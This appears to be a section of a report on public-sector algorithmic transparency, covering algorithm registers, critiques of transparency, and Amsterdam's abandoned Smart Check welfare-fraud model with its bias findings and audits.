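Even less is known about who reads algorithm registers, although Peljto and colleagues cite a 2024 count of 69 active ones worldwide. In *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, Arriagada and Garrido (2024) studied three registers, run by a Chilean university, the European Commission and the British government. They interviewed three people who ran the registers and six who contributed to or used them. Most users were researchers and public officials, and some of the officials were looking for ideas for their own projects.

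None of the teams running the three registers regularly measured their effect. The Chilean team checked visitor numbers about every six months and found that most visits followed press coverage. Arriagada and Garrido found little evidence of who read the British register or why. A member of the British team said its value might lie in "just it being there for scrutiny purposes rather than for anyone to read". The team's research had found that people like to know the information is available because they assume experts will check it, so their confidence is misplaced if no expert does.

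Experts who consult algorithm registers are often disappointed. For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands who build registers or might use them to hold agencies to account. Those from oversight bodies and campaign groups did not find the registers useful, partly because agencies choose what to disclose. Peljto and colleagues report that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and that only 5% of entries included an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights.

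Nieuwenhuizen found a possible benefit inside the agencies. To fill in an entry, officials have to ask why they use a system, what law allows it and what could go wrong. This could improve a system even if no outsider examines it, but the improvement would be hard to verify from outside.

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tested how far a register entry could take people who already knew the field. They brought together eight municipal staff, ombudsmen and members of campaign groups to map a Dutch city's system for assessing welfare claims. The system, Avola, applies written legal rules, and caseworkers make the final decision.

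The eight participants identified several dangers, including wrongful refusals, the tool performing worse over time, and claimants being unable to contest a mistake. De Troya and colleagues say nobody could have seen these dangers from the register alone. The group was small, but its members were much better prepared than an ordinary claimant would be.

### Seeing, understanding and governing

In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford describe ten limits of transparency and argue that people too easily assume that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. In Chicago, for example, anyone could see the large weights on the inspector groups from the start. Singh and colleagues had to compare inspectors at the same restaurants to show that strictness explained much of the difference between the groups, and only the city could change the model in response.

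Their argument also applies to what an agency chooses to show. A city could publish every rule in a system like Avola and still leave claimants with nobody to call about a wrong refusal. Reading the rules would not reveal that problem, because it lies in how the office works.

The usual reply is that disclosure doesn't have to inform everybody. It can give courts, journalists and auditors information they can use, and they may be able to force a change. *Transparent to whom* similarly concludes that accountability depends on a critical audience. De Troya and colleagues explain that Dutch municipal ombudsmen report to the city council and that the municipality must cooperate with their investigations. Campaign groups lack that authority but can take their findings to someone who has it.

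Even a register entry with few details can help people begin to scrutinize an algorithm. A member of the Chilean team told Arriagada and Garrido that once people know an algorithm exists, they can request more information under the transparency law or challenge a decision. In Spain, Civio used BOSCO's design documents to show that the program was wrong, then went to court for the code. French campaigners have used CNAF's published weights in a case before the country's highest administrative court.

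The reply is convincing where someone can compel an agency to answer, but weaker for Chicago, where the reviewers could only offer advice. Ananny and Crawford's point holds in both situations, because a court order to release code does not fix the code, as Civio's long wait after its victory shows.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam gave outsiders unusually good access to a welfare model before using it on live applications. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the city immediately handed over everything the reporters requested in early 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes an earlier investigation, for which the reporters had spent two years pursuing a model, its code and its training data.

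The city had been designing the model, Smart Check, since 2019. Caseworkers normally read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. Smart Check was supposed to take over the first step, flagging fewer people but finding more real problems. It used 15 inputs, including applicants' assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

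*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center, describes how the city consulted a council of 15 benefit recipients and advocates before the pilot. The council persuaded the city to use fewer inputs and to drop age. In March 2022 it asked the city to abandon the project, arguing that checking everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

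### The first bias and the correction

In May 2022 the city's own analysts found that the model was biased against migrants and men. It was 14% more likely to flag men wrongly than women, and almost twice as likely to flag applicants with a non-Western nationality wrongly as those with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

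| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure to test fairness because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off. By the last measure, Dutch applicants were worse off, since flags on them were more likely to be mistakes. As in the COMPAS dispute, which group seemed to be treated unfairly depended on the measure used.

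The analysts corrected the bias by changing the weight of each past case in the training data. For non-Western applicants, they gave less weight to cases that had deserved investigation and more weight to cases that had not. They did the opposite for Western applicants. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared, and the city decided to try the model on real applications.

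### The live pilot

The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was not noticeably better at identifying the applications that needed investigation.

The model flagged too many people because more than half the cases in its training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. If about half the training cases and 7% of real applications deserved investigation, and the two groups were otherwise alike, an application scoring 0.56 would have only about a 9% chance of deserving investigation. Lighthouse thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

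The reversed bias is harder to explain, and the 22% difference may be less reliable than it sounds. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, it would have wrongly flagged about 18 more women than men, which could easily be due to chance. If the rates were 30% and 36.6%, the difference would be about 53 people, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

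The accounts also differ on how the city compared the model with its staff. In the Pulitzer Center's version, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. In Lighthouse's account of its methods, the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' first check, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If so, the comparison relied on how caseworkers had done with earlier applications.

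In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, announced the end of the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Some of the team had wanted another year to improve the model.

### What the city found and what outsiders found

| Problem | Who found it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
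| Original model wrongly flagged migrants and men more often | City | City corrected for nationality only |
| Caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often | City | City promised a report on staff bias, then postponed it several times |
| Live model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often | City | City stopped the pilot |
| Live model flagged more people and was no better than staff at finding problems | City | City stopped the pilot |
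| Model wrongly flagged applicants with children more often | Lighthouse and partners | City said it had not checked this |
| Correction for nationality widened the gap for full-time parents | Lighthouse | City had already shelved the model |

The city found the faults that ended the project. Lighthouse and its partners published their investigation in June 2025, long after the pilot, so their findings cannot have been the reason for stopping it. *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the decision to autumn 2024 instead of November 2023, but both dates are before publication.

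But the prospect of criticism may have mattered. Groot Wassink later told the council that a pilot with such a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify and that other parties would have been right to object. Officials who know that reporters already have the files have less reason to hope that nobody will notice. Nieuwenhuizen's idea that disclosure disciplines agencies seems plausible here, though the city might have stopped anyway.

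The reporters' main contribution was to test a group the city had overlooked. Data protection law prevented the city from giving them individual records, so they sent their tests to officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The results covered eight characteristics, including parenthood, before and after the model's correction.

This arrangement also revealed a problem with the city's records. When officials repeated parts of the original analysis, they could not recreate the split between training and test cases, and some results differed from the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, and the overall conclusions were the same. But an outsider with only the published report would have had little chance of reproducing the analysis, since the city itself could not fully do so.

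Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had raised a more basic objection before the pilot, that correcting the model for migrants as a whole could still leave it unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The later finding about parents was another example of this weakness. The city had such advice early enough to act on it, whereas the published audit could only help with future systems.

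### After the model was gone

After stopping Smart Check, the city went back to relying on welfare caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that returning to this process was also a choice. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser, said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

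*Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register, marks the system as out of use but still describes the model as treating almost all groups more equally than the existing process and judging applications better than staff do. Officials last changed the entry in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot had failed on both points.

A reader who relied on the Smart Check entry would learn that the city had stopped using a successful model, but not why. NL Digital Government quotes an official who calls registration "just the starting point". An agency could have fixed the entry by adding two sentences on the pilot's results and a link to the audit.

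### Whether AI can supply more examiners

AI tools could make this kind of work cheaper. Their clearest use on British public-sector code in 2026 has been to look for security flaws, as ControlPlane did. A scan for leaked passwords would not detect an unfair weight, because the weight is valid code. But an AI agent could do much of the programming in a fairness audit, such as refitting Chicago's model and testing different schedules.

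An agent could also test far more groups than Amsterdam did. If told to check every characteristic in the city's records, it would probably have tried parenthood. But some gaps will appear by chance. If an agent tests 100 groups that the model treats equally, using the usual 5% significance threshold, about five will appear to face bias. Somebody would have to check those results on new cases before accusing the city of bias.

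AI would help less with the other obstacles. Amsterdam's officials still had to run the tests on records that outsiders could not see, and Chicago's officials knew about changes that were missing from the data. Agencies also need staff to handle reviewers' reports. Chicago left Kannan's 2019 report about its data open for at least five years, and further reports would have had to wait too.
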